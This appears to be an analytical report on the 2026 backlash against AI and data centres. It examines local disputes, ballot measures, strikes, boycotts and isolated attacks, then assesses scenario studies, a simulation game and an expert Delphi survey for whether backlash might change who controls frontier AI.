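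Michigan's governor, Gretchen Whitmer, attended the ground-breaking on 1 June 2026 with the chief executives of all three companies, according to *AI backlash* (Lim, 2026). By July the project's estimated cost had passed $43 billion, and the township was about to vote on a 12-year tax break for Oracle, according to *Saline Township to vote on 12-year tax break* (Braddock, 2026).

The board approved the tax break for the Saline data center. A resident and her attorney then appealed to the State Tax Commission, arguing that the township had skipped crucial steps (Michigan Advance, *In bid to stop Saline Data Center tax break*, 2026). Another dispute concerned the Saline River, the subject of a new permit request (Braddock, *Saline River at center of permit request*, 2026). At a protest on 30 July, one demonstrator carried a "Water is Life" sign.

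None of these objections depends on anyone having lost work to AI, so the case offers little support for the third link. It fits better with anger at concentrated power, since a developer with wealthy customers overcame the refusal of elected local officials within weeks. But the landowners also had rights, and courts protect property owners from hostile majorities in disputes over much smaller buildings too.

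Local leaders in other Michigan towns also say they can't stop data centres, and residents who tried to recall officials over their votes have struggled to get the question on the ballot (Figueroa Nogueira, *Residents and officials feeling powerless in Michigan data center fights*, 2026). When the city of Gibraltar imposed a one-year moratorium, a developer sued (CBS News, *Data center developer accuses Gibraltar city officials of unlawfully imposing 1-year moratorium*, 2026).

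### Are the complaints about bills, water and jobs right?

The complaint about electricity bills has the weakest support, at least for the period up to 2024. Garimella cites two papers that found no good evidence that data centres had raised prices significantly by then, and says data centres lowered bills in some places.

A large new customer can lower bills because it shares the fixed cost of the grid. Suppose a grid costs $1 billion a year and delivers 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so customers must pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover it. A data centre then adds 2 billion kilowatt-hours. If serving it costs an extra $100 million a year, the charge falls to 9.2 cents ($1.1 billion divided by 12 billion). If it costs an extra $200 million, the charge stays at 10 cents, and if it costs an extra $400 million, the charge rises to 11.7 cents for everyone.

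The second outcome has become more likely as spare capacity runs out. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states, pays power plants in advance to be available. The price of that capacity rose roughly ninefold for the year starting in June 2025, and PJM's independent monitor attributed most of the increase to data centres. Studies that end in 2024 don't cover that increase, so people may be right to worry about future bills even if data centres did not raise their past ones.

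Data centres' water use is mostly a local problem. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centres directly consumed about 66 billion litres in 2023, roughly what 160,000 American families use at home. Generating their electricity consumed about 12 times as much water. Those are small amounts for a country of more than 330 million people, but a single site can strain a small town's wells in a dry summer. Cooling systems that recirculate their water, like the one planned in Saline Township, reduce this risk but often use more electricity.

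Residents' claim that data centres bring few permanent jobs is better supported. Garimella estimates that a campus the size of a shopping mall may employ a few hundred technicians and guards. If the Saline Township site employed 400 people, it would cost more than $100 million per job. In Ilion, New York, the developers of a 200-megawatt project promise just over 274 permanent jobs and more than 1,000 in construction, according to the Rockefeller Institute. Those totals include jobs from the housing and businesses planned for the same site.

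Residents can resent a data centre for employing too few people without sharing the fear in the backlash hypothesis that AI will take people's jobs. Garimella argues that the shortage of local jobs also explains why no local group defends data centres the way workers once defended polluting factories.

### Opposition outside the United States

European disputes over data centres began before most people had used a chatbot. Amsterdam paused new ones in 2019 because they used so much land and electricity. Meta halted plans for a huge site in the Dutch town of Zeewolde in 2022 after the main party opposed to it won the local election. Dublin has had tight limits on new grid connections since 2021, and data centres used more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity in 2024. Fear of losing work to generative AI can't explain the earliest of these conflicts, which closely resemble the American ones.

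More recent opposition has spread widely. Luccioni and LaCroix report temporary halts to data-centre construction in Hamilton, Ontario, and in Thailand, and protests against AI development in India, the United Kingdom and France. The protests in India show that a country can have both many AI enthusiasts and an active opposition.

### Refusal at work and consumer boycotts

Labour disputes are closer to what the third link predicts, because the people protesting are those whose work AI threatens. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Under their contract, studios cannot require writers to use AI, but writers may use it if the studio agrees. Video-game performers went on strike for almost a year from July 2024, mainly to make companies get their consent and pay them when copying their voices or movements. Both groups bargained over who controls the technology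 and who earns money from it, rather than trying to abolish it.

Some workers also resist AI more quietly. In a 2025 survey for Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, 31 per cent of employees admitted to "sabotaging" their employer's AI strategy. The word is misleading, because the figure includes people who only refused to use AI tools. Some probably feared for their jobs, but others may have found the tools poor or resented having no choice.

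At a University of Arizona graduation ceremony in May 2026, the audience booed the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt when he described the coming "technological transformation", according to The Week. This fits the third link, because new graduates in exposed occupations face weak hiring. However, booing a billionaire is easy and could express many grievances.

Boycotts have so far had limited effects. In 2025 many users of Duolingo, the language-learning app, promised to delete it after its chief executive announced an "AI-first" policy that would replace some contractors. That summer the app had about 40 per cent more daily users than a year earlier. Early in 2026 the QuitGPT campaign urged people to leave ChatGPT, partly over OpenAI's agreement with the US military, and Anthropic's Claude rose to the top of Apple's American app chart around the same time. People who replace one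 chatbot with another are rejecting a company rather than AI itself, which is evidence against the fourth link.

### Threats and violence

A small number of people have threatened or attacked targets connected with AI. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside after a reported threat from a man once associated with Stop AI, a protest group that says it is non-violent. In April 2026 someone fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor and left a note opposing data centres. The councillor had supported one. Days later, a man attacked the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Prosecutors said the suspect had written about AI's danger to humanity. Nobody was hurt in these incidents.

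Luccioni and LaCroix describe two attacks on property abroad, one on a data centre under construction in Amsterdam and one on Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal. Vandals wrote "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on the institute's walls. This suggests that some attackers do not distinguish between data centres and other targets connected with AI.

The reported motives include a local building dispute, fear of human extinction and general hostility to the industry. No public evidence ties any of these attacks to a job the attacker had lost to AI. The target of an attack also doesn't always indicate its motive. In June 2025, crowds in Los Angeles burned several Waymo driverless taxis during protests against immigration raids.

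Some extremists reject technology itself. Mauro Lubrano's book *Stop the Machines* (2025) traces this idea through anarchist, environmental and far-right movements. Their members saw modern technology as the enemy long before AI threatened anyone's job, so they are poor evidence that hostility to AI spreads to other technology. AI may still help such movements recruit.

Polls can't predict how much violence there will be. If 70 per cent of American adults oppose data centres nearby, that is about 190 million people, and 20 attackers would be roughly one in 10 million of them. The amount of violence may depend more on whether people believe peaceful methods work. Voters in Monterey Park could stop a data centre, whereas opponents in Saline Township persuaded their elected board and still lost. Most frustrated people never turn to violence, but repeated defeats like that make it easier for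 extremists to argue for it.

People who fear extinction from AI have also protested peacefully. In September 2025, activists went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London, demanding an end to the race to build more powerful AI rather than protection for jobs.

### Why people oppose data centres

The simplest explanation for the opposition is local harm, which matches the reasons people give. At a meeting in Tonawanda, New York, hundreds of residents raised concerns about pollution, utility bills, property values, noise and the character of the community, according to the Rockefeller Institute. One compared the project to Love Canal, a notorious toxic-waste site nearby. In Massena, a project with 316 diesel generators raised concerns about noise and air pollution.

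Stated reasons may understate fear for jobs, however. A planning board can reject a building because of noise or traffic, but usually not because the software inside might replace workers, so someone who fears for their job has good reason to talk about noise instead. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) lists the fear that AI will eliminate jobs among voters' motives nationally, alongside bills, water and the size of the buildings.

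Local costs also don't explain why companies' promises achieve so little. Garimella describes residents who refused to believe anything the companies said about cooling, jobs or taxes, and took offers of money as a sign of a hidden catch. If people were worried only about their bills, a credible promise to cover any increase should have satisfied many of them.

Distrust left over from social media may partly explain the backlash. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor quoted in The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026), said that many Americans, judging by the past 20 years of technology, doubt they will be among the winners. Garimella adds that people have a power over data centres that they lacked over social media. A data centre needs land, zoning and permits, whereas Facebook could launch without any town's permission.

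Anger at elites is closely related. Gina Hinojosa, who won the Texas governor's race in November, said of data centres that "the people have no say" (Bickerton, 2026, *Texas hits brakes on data centers*). She also wanted to stop developers using non-disclosure agreements, which can keep residents from learning who is behind a project. Powerful supporters of AI have sometimes fed this resentment. Trump said that communities opposed to data centres "want to end up being backwards and poor" (Uko, 2026, *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*), and one executive described critics as "cave people".

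This evidence suggests that concentration can provoke hostility directly rather than through job losses. But it can't fully separate the effect of concentration from that of size, because residents might be just as angry if 20 small companies shared the same noisy building.

Alarm from campaigners and AI companies explains the hunger strikes, and perhaps the attack on Altman's home, better than it explains the data-centre disputes. People who fear extinction would presumably object to the most advanced models wherever they run, but residents mostly object to particular buildings. The alarm may still make people less willing to tolerate a noisy data centre whose owner says its product could be dangerous.

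Foreign influence is the weakest general explanation for the opposition. Some in the technology industry have called it a Chinese operation, and Garimella accepts that foreign governments have almost certainly amplified it. But amplifying an existing dispute is much easier than creating one. More than 350 residents attended a town meeting in Lysander, New York, to oppose a project they would have to live beside, and online accounts can't produce that kind of turnout. A claim that foreign campaigns had more than a small effect would need evidence that opposition grew faster where people had seen the campaigns' messages.

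Local burdens therefore seem to explain where disputes start. Distrust and a sense of powerlessness help explain why they spread and why offers of money rarely settle them. Fear for jobs probably adds to the opposition, but the hearings and ballot measures can't show how much.

### Whether it is a moral panic

The campaigns against data centres do not fit the idea of a moral panic well. In Cohen's pattern, public figures and the press lead the alarm, and the people blamed have little power. The companies being blamed for data centres are among the richest in the world, and residents usually acted first, with politicians following them. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, boasted about Amazon's $20 billion investment in 2025 but was condemning "predatory developers" by August 2026, as VandeHei and Allen recount.

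Whether the opposition is proportionate is harder to judge. Some claims about utility bills and national water use go beyond the evidence, but residents are right that data centres create few permanent jobs, and a pause for further study is a moderate response to uncertain harms. A permanent ban on all data centres, whatever their size or purpose, is harder to defend on those grounds.

Luccioni and LaCroix's idea that AI companies themselves spread panic may fit warnings about superintelligence, but in data-centre disputes the companies have tried to reassure people.

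People have also opposed some facilities that are not obviously for frontier AI. In Albany, residents protested against a 180-megawatt project, although the developer called it an "edge" data centre, which serves nearby customers' ordinary data needs. This might be a small sign of the spread that the fourth link predicts, but the protesters cited utility costs and a lack of community benefits, which are concerns about any large user of electricity. They also may not have believed the developer's description.

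### Elections, company offers and Congress

On 3 November 2026 voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and all but one went against the industry, according to Trapnell. In Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, Piqua and Granville banned data centres outright, while Conneaut and Defiance banned those using more than 25 megawatts. A Wisconsin community will require a public vote on any development costing more than $450 million. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Some of the other measures were only advisory.

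These votes are better evidence of voters' motives than a candidate's victory, because each concerned a single subject. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, names energy bills, land use and local control as the main concerns. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, emphasises utility costs, pollution and a years-long campaign by Black environmental organisers. AFP's *'We're not for sale'* (2026) reports that the anger crossed party lines. But places that hold such votes usually have an active opposition already, so the results overstate how strongly a typical town would oppose data centres.

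The effect of data centres on the larger races is harder to judge. In Ohio the Democrat Sherrod Brown called his opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and beat him. Hinojosa defeated Abbott in Texas after promising an immediate moratorium, but Abbott had already ordered a pause, so voters weren't choosing between a supporter and an opponent of the industry. Republicans used the issue too. Their candidate for governor of Wisconsin attacked his Democratic opponent for wanting the state to become a global AI hub.

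The policy effects could be large whatever decided those races. About 40 per cent of planned American data centre capacity is in states that want a pause (Stock and Thornton, 2026, *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity*). Texas alone has about a quarter of the planned AI construction. A long pause there would push developers towards other states and countries. It could also increase concentration, because companies that already own large data centres would face fewer new competitors.

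Companies have responded with better offers. Microsoft promised to pay enough for electricity that its data centres don't raise household bills, and to stop asking for local tax breaks. Anthropic made a similar promise about grid costs. Meta announced a $1 billion fund for teachers, police and fire departments in communities that host its data centres, and OpenAI has been courting state and local officials. The investor Kevin O'Leary said his project in Utah would shrink after lawmakers demanded cuts, according to Fox Business. Electricity promises address a specific complaint, and outsiders can check whether companies keep them. A general fund has neither advantage and is more likely to look like a bribe to people who already distrust the company.

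Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new AI data centres in December 2025. The following March, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill, which has not become law. Sanders argued that a pause would give democracy time to catch up and help ensure that AI benefits workers as well as the very rich. Like the backlash hypothesis, his argument links data centres to jobs and concentrated wealth, but the towns, counties and governors that imposed the pauses now in force mostly gave other reasons.

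## Scenarios, simulation games and expert judgement

Scenario writers, game designers and surveyed experts mostly expect a few companies and governments to keep control of frontier AI, and some also imagine a public backlash. But none has modelled how a backlash might change who holds that control. Their work can expose gaps in the backlash hypothesis without showing how likely it is to be true.

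### How the British government builds its scenarios

The UK's Government Office for Science has written two sets of five scenarios about AI in 2030 so that officials can test policies against them. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) drew on more than 70 experts and was partly a rushed product of the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. *AI Scenarios 2030* updated it in June 2026.

For the first edition, the team chose five major uncertainties: AI's capability, its ownership, its safety, how widely people use it, and geopolitics. Two extreme outcomes for each gave 32 combinations. The team removed those that seemed incoherent, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

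The experts voted for variety rather than probability, so a plausible story in this set is not a forecast. If each uncertainty were an independent coin toss, any one combination of outcomes would have a 3 per cent chance, and all five stories together would cover only 16 per cent of the possibilities. Adding details makes a story easier to imagine but less likely to come true, because every detail has to be right. The office gives no likelihoods and expects the future to mix elements of several stories.

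Both editions also leave out any new action by the UK government, so that officials can try out their own ideas. This makes them a poor guide to the effects of a backlash, because angry voters usually change an industry through government action.

### Ownership, jobs and public reaction in the two editions

According to the 2024 edition, a few large companies would probably dominate frontier AI for the next few years, with change more likely later. Its story "AI Disrupts the Workforce" is the closest to the backlash hypothesis. In it, technology firms control capable but specialised AI systems, automation starts to disrupt work, and businesses profit while the public reacts strongly against them.

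The 2026 edition treats job displacement as a separate uncertainty and scores each story from 1 to 5. In the table, a high score for spread of control means many companies and countries compete at the frontier and access is wide.

| Scenario | Spread of control | Job displacement | Public reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 3 | 1 | Considerable opposition; populist parties campaign against AI |
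| Open Frontier | 5 | 3 | Mixed |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 2 | Fairly high trust |
| Transformation Economy | 1 | 4 | Large protests; AI is the decisive political issue |
| Take-Off | 2 | 5 | Mass protests by part of the population |

The two most concentrated scenarios have the most job losses and the largest protests. This pattern was built into the scenarios, so it is not evidence for the hypothesis. They assume that very capable AI replaces more workers and also favours large companies, because it requires vast amounts of data and compute.

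In the other stories, these effects do not all occur together. In Open Frontier, many companies compete, but employers still lay off junior staff and some managers. Slow Burn has the fewest job losses but considerable public opposition, so hostility in these stories does not depend on mass unemployment.

The 2026 edition is more confident than its predecessor about ownership, and expects the frontier market to remain "highly concentrated" towards 2030. This judgement is based on research and expert advice. It can't be a result of the scenarios, because one of them, Open Frontier, describes the opposite.

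### Assumptions that events have overtaken

Progress in AI has made the 2024 edition's scenario "AI Disappoints" out of date. In that scenario, AI improves more slowly than many expected and investors lose interest. The 2026 edition cites the evaluation group METR, which measures how long a software task can be, in human working time, for AI to complete it about half the time. That length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. In "Slow Burn", the scenario that replaces "AI Disappoints", AI writes nearly all code by 2030 even though progress has slowed.

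The authors also corrected an inconsistency in the first edition, which combined widespread job losses with a middling adoption score of 3. They raised the score to 5 because AI can't displace large numbers of workers unless many firms use it.

Parts of the 2026 edition already look dated too. In Take-Off, which is set from 2029 onwards, the US government controls access to the best systems and the public has to wait for them. The restrictions on Claude Mythos Preview and its successor were a milder version of this arrangement, and they came years earlier than in the scenario.

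In an annex, the Government Office for Science assumes for all five scenarios that public backlash has not prevented the events described. This is the most important assumption for the backlash hypothesis. Weeks after publication, New York paused large new data centres, and Texas also ordered a pause. The industry is still building quickly, so the assumption may yet hold, but it now needs justification.

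### Intelligence Rising, a game without a public

In a simulation game, the players' decisions produce the story. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to build AI powerful enough to transform society. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent.

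Each turn covers two years. A team chooses two policy actions, such as recruiting researchers or launching a cyberattack, and divides its research effort among AI projects. It can keep these choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice.

Three facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024 and concluded that the power to steer AI is "very unequally distributed", partly because the best models need so much compute. Their recollections are the study's data, and they had completed written forms for only 17 of the games. Each facilitator listed lessons separately, and the three then grouped them in a session led by a colleague. But they had designed the game together and compared notes for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three independent observers.

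The rules also partly determine the conclusion about power. A game that rewards AI research will make any team without a laboratory look weak. In early versions, the designers added teams that had neither advanced AI research nor authority over it, but these teams had few useful actions and rarely changed the outcome. That may be realistic for a small country's government, but it could also mean that the game had no good way to represent a union, a court or a protest movement.

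No team plays the public. Public feeling enters mainly through American elections, which take place every second turn. The facilitator decides them with dice, after considering factors such as the economy, foreign interference and unrest over unemployment. As an invented example, suppose the governing party normally wins with a roll of 3 or more on a six-sided die, but mass unemployment raises this to 5 or more. The party's chance of winning would fall from two in three to one in three, but only because the facilitator chose those numbers.

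AI became the deciding election issue in only a few games, and only near the end. The choice of players may have contributed to this. In at least 25 of the games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. They may find it easier to imagine a race between laboratories than public anger at a planning meeting.

### What 272 experts think about centralised power

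A Delphi study collects anonymous judgements from experts over several rounds. Between rounds, the experts see each other's answers and reasons, and can change their minds without deferring to the most famous participant. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a three-round Delphi study in late 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries.

One of the study's 24 risks was "power centralization", in which AI concentrates power and resources in certain groups, especially those that own or have access to powerful systems, and the benefits are shared unfairly. Experts who knew about this risk divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). The mean severity was 3.47, almost the same as the highest score for any risk, 3.49. For example, an expert would produce a mean of 3.47 by giving 4 points to negligible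 harm, 14 to minor, 31 to substantial, 33 to severe and 18 to catastrophic:

0.04 × 1 + 0.14 × 2 + 0.31 × 3 + 0.33 × 4 + 0.18 × 5 = 3.47

On average, the experts gave power centralization an 18.0 per cent chance (95 per cent confidence interval: 12.1 to 24.8 per cent) of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments took no further measures against AI risks. With practical, cost-effective measures, the estimate fell to 11 per cent. When all the experts picked their three greatest concerns, 23.5 per cent included power centralization, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 per cent.

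Saeri and colleagues counted the experts as agreeing only when at least 90 per cent of ratings were within one point of the median and more than 60 per cent were equal to it. By this rule, the experts agreed that AI users were extremely vulnerable to power centralization.

However, the researchers applied the rule only to ratings of who was vulnerable and who was responsible. They reported averages for severity, and the experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, so the 18 per cent is an average of conflicting opinions. Its confidence interval estimates how much the average might change with another group of similar experts, but gives little indication of whether such experts are right.

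The number is harder to interpret because the experts might have had very different events in mind, such as a dictatorship or an expensive market failure. The definition of catastrophe covers more than a million deaths, a worldwide collapse of democracy, and financial losses above $100 billion, which is as much as the five largest US technology firms expected to invest every two months in 2026.

The experts may also be unusually worried. Some nominated themselves, and 79 per cent were from Europe or North America. The researchers chose them for their knowledge of AI risks rather than their forecasting record. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

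The study did not examine how the public would react, but it cites an argument similar to Carvalho's, that strikes, boycotts and votes may lose some of their power as AI replaces people's work. If that is right, a backlash would become less effective as people gained more reasons for it.

### Experts who expect deeper divides

Elon University in North Carolina has long canvassed experts about the future of digital life, often with the Pew Research Center. The organisers invite people they consider knowledgeable, and those who choose to reply explain their answers in their own words. The respondents are not a random sample, so the percentages describe only their views.

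In the summer of 2020, 915 people answered a question about life in 2025. Forty-seven per cent expected it to be mostly worse for most people, and 39 per cent expected it to be mostly better. A common worry was that people with good connections and digital skills would pull further ahead of those without them. Many respondents had the pandemic in mind, and ChatGPT had not yet been released.

In a canvassing of 305 respondents published in 2023, 37 per cent were more concerned than excited about the changes they expected by 2035, 18 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 42 per cent were equally concerned and excited. Some expected that profit and political power would keep shaping digital systems and that inequality would grow as a result.

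These explanations are more useful than the percentages because researchers can check them. For instance, Microsoft's estimates of AI use only partly support the prediction of widening divides, because the gap between the Global North and South grew in percentage points but hardly at all as a ratio.

### Why AI's path might branch

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises scenarios in which people gradually lose control to AI and hardly resist. Its premise is that people act on what they believe, even if they are wrong. If enough customers believe that a sound bank is failing, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, people who blame AI for layoffs may organise against it whether or not it caused the layoffs.

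Two opposing groups could then form, one whose income depends on the AI industry and another that has lost work or independence because of it. Their conflict could change laws and investment in ways that are often hard to reverse. Results would also differ between countries. European welfare states might soften job losses, while the Chinese government could control both the use of AI and public discussion of it. Jedlička therefore expects AI's path to branch instead of unfolding smoothly. In Kilian's theory of structural risk, AI and society likewise change each other.

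Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden social break caused by the expectation of transformative AI. This break could happen before such AI exists, and might even prevent anyone from building it. The data-centre pauses of 2026 are a small example of resistance changing policy before AI has caused mass unemployment.

The theory's main weakness is that almost any outcome would fit it. Jedlička accepts that unrest could turn against AI companies or the people trying to restrain them, or could strengthen the existing order if the authorities suppress it. The paper doesn't specify when each would happen, and Jedlička doesn't present the theory as a complete predictive model. The paper's historical examples include the Luddites and the Swing riots but few technologies that spread peacefully, so they can't show how often serious conflict occurs.

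### Could a backlash change who controls AI?

None of these sources models this feedback. In the British scenarios, hostility deters some organisations from using AI, but ownership changes for other reasons. A stock market fall ruins many start-ups in Slow Burn, while a similar fall in Open Frontier leads to a more competitive market. In Intelligence Rising, governments often try to take over companies or form partnerships with them late in the game, mainly because they fear a rival state. The game treats start-ups only as outside shocks, so it can't show a backlash driving them out. Jedlička suggests that unrest could entrench or overturn the existing order, but does not work out how it would affect large and small developers.

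That effect would depend on how governments responded to the backlash. If a new rule cost every developer $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would lose 0.1 per cent of it, but one with $100 million would lose half and might close. A rule that applied only to very large training runs would spare the small company.

A pause on data centres could work in either direction. Suppose five large companies own 8 of a region's 10 gigawatts of capacity, and developers plan to build 10 more:

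- If the large companies had planned to build 4 of the 10, their share would have fallen from 80 to 60 per cent (12/20). A pause protects their position.
- If they had planned to build 9 of the 10, their share would have risen to 85 per cent (17/20). A pause prevents the increase.

Recent trends look more like the second case, since the five largest hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute has been rising. A pause that stopped everyone equally might therefore slow concentration. But a large company can put newer chips in its existing buildings or build elsewhere, while a start-up that rents computing power may face higher prices.

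Other forms of backlash would have different effects. A boycott can move customers from one large developer to another. If a serious attack led governments to ban open-weight releases, the leading companies would lose some of their main competitors. Nationalisation would transfer control to politicians without spreading it more widely.

Researchers could start to test the feedback by finding out who owned the cancelled data-centre projects. If small developers abandoned a larger share of their plans than hyperscalers did in the same states, that would suggest local opposition is strengthening the largest companies.
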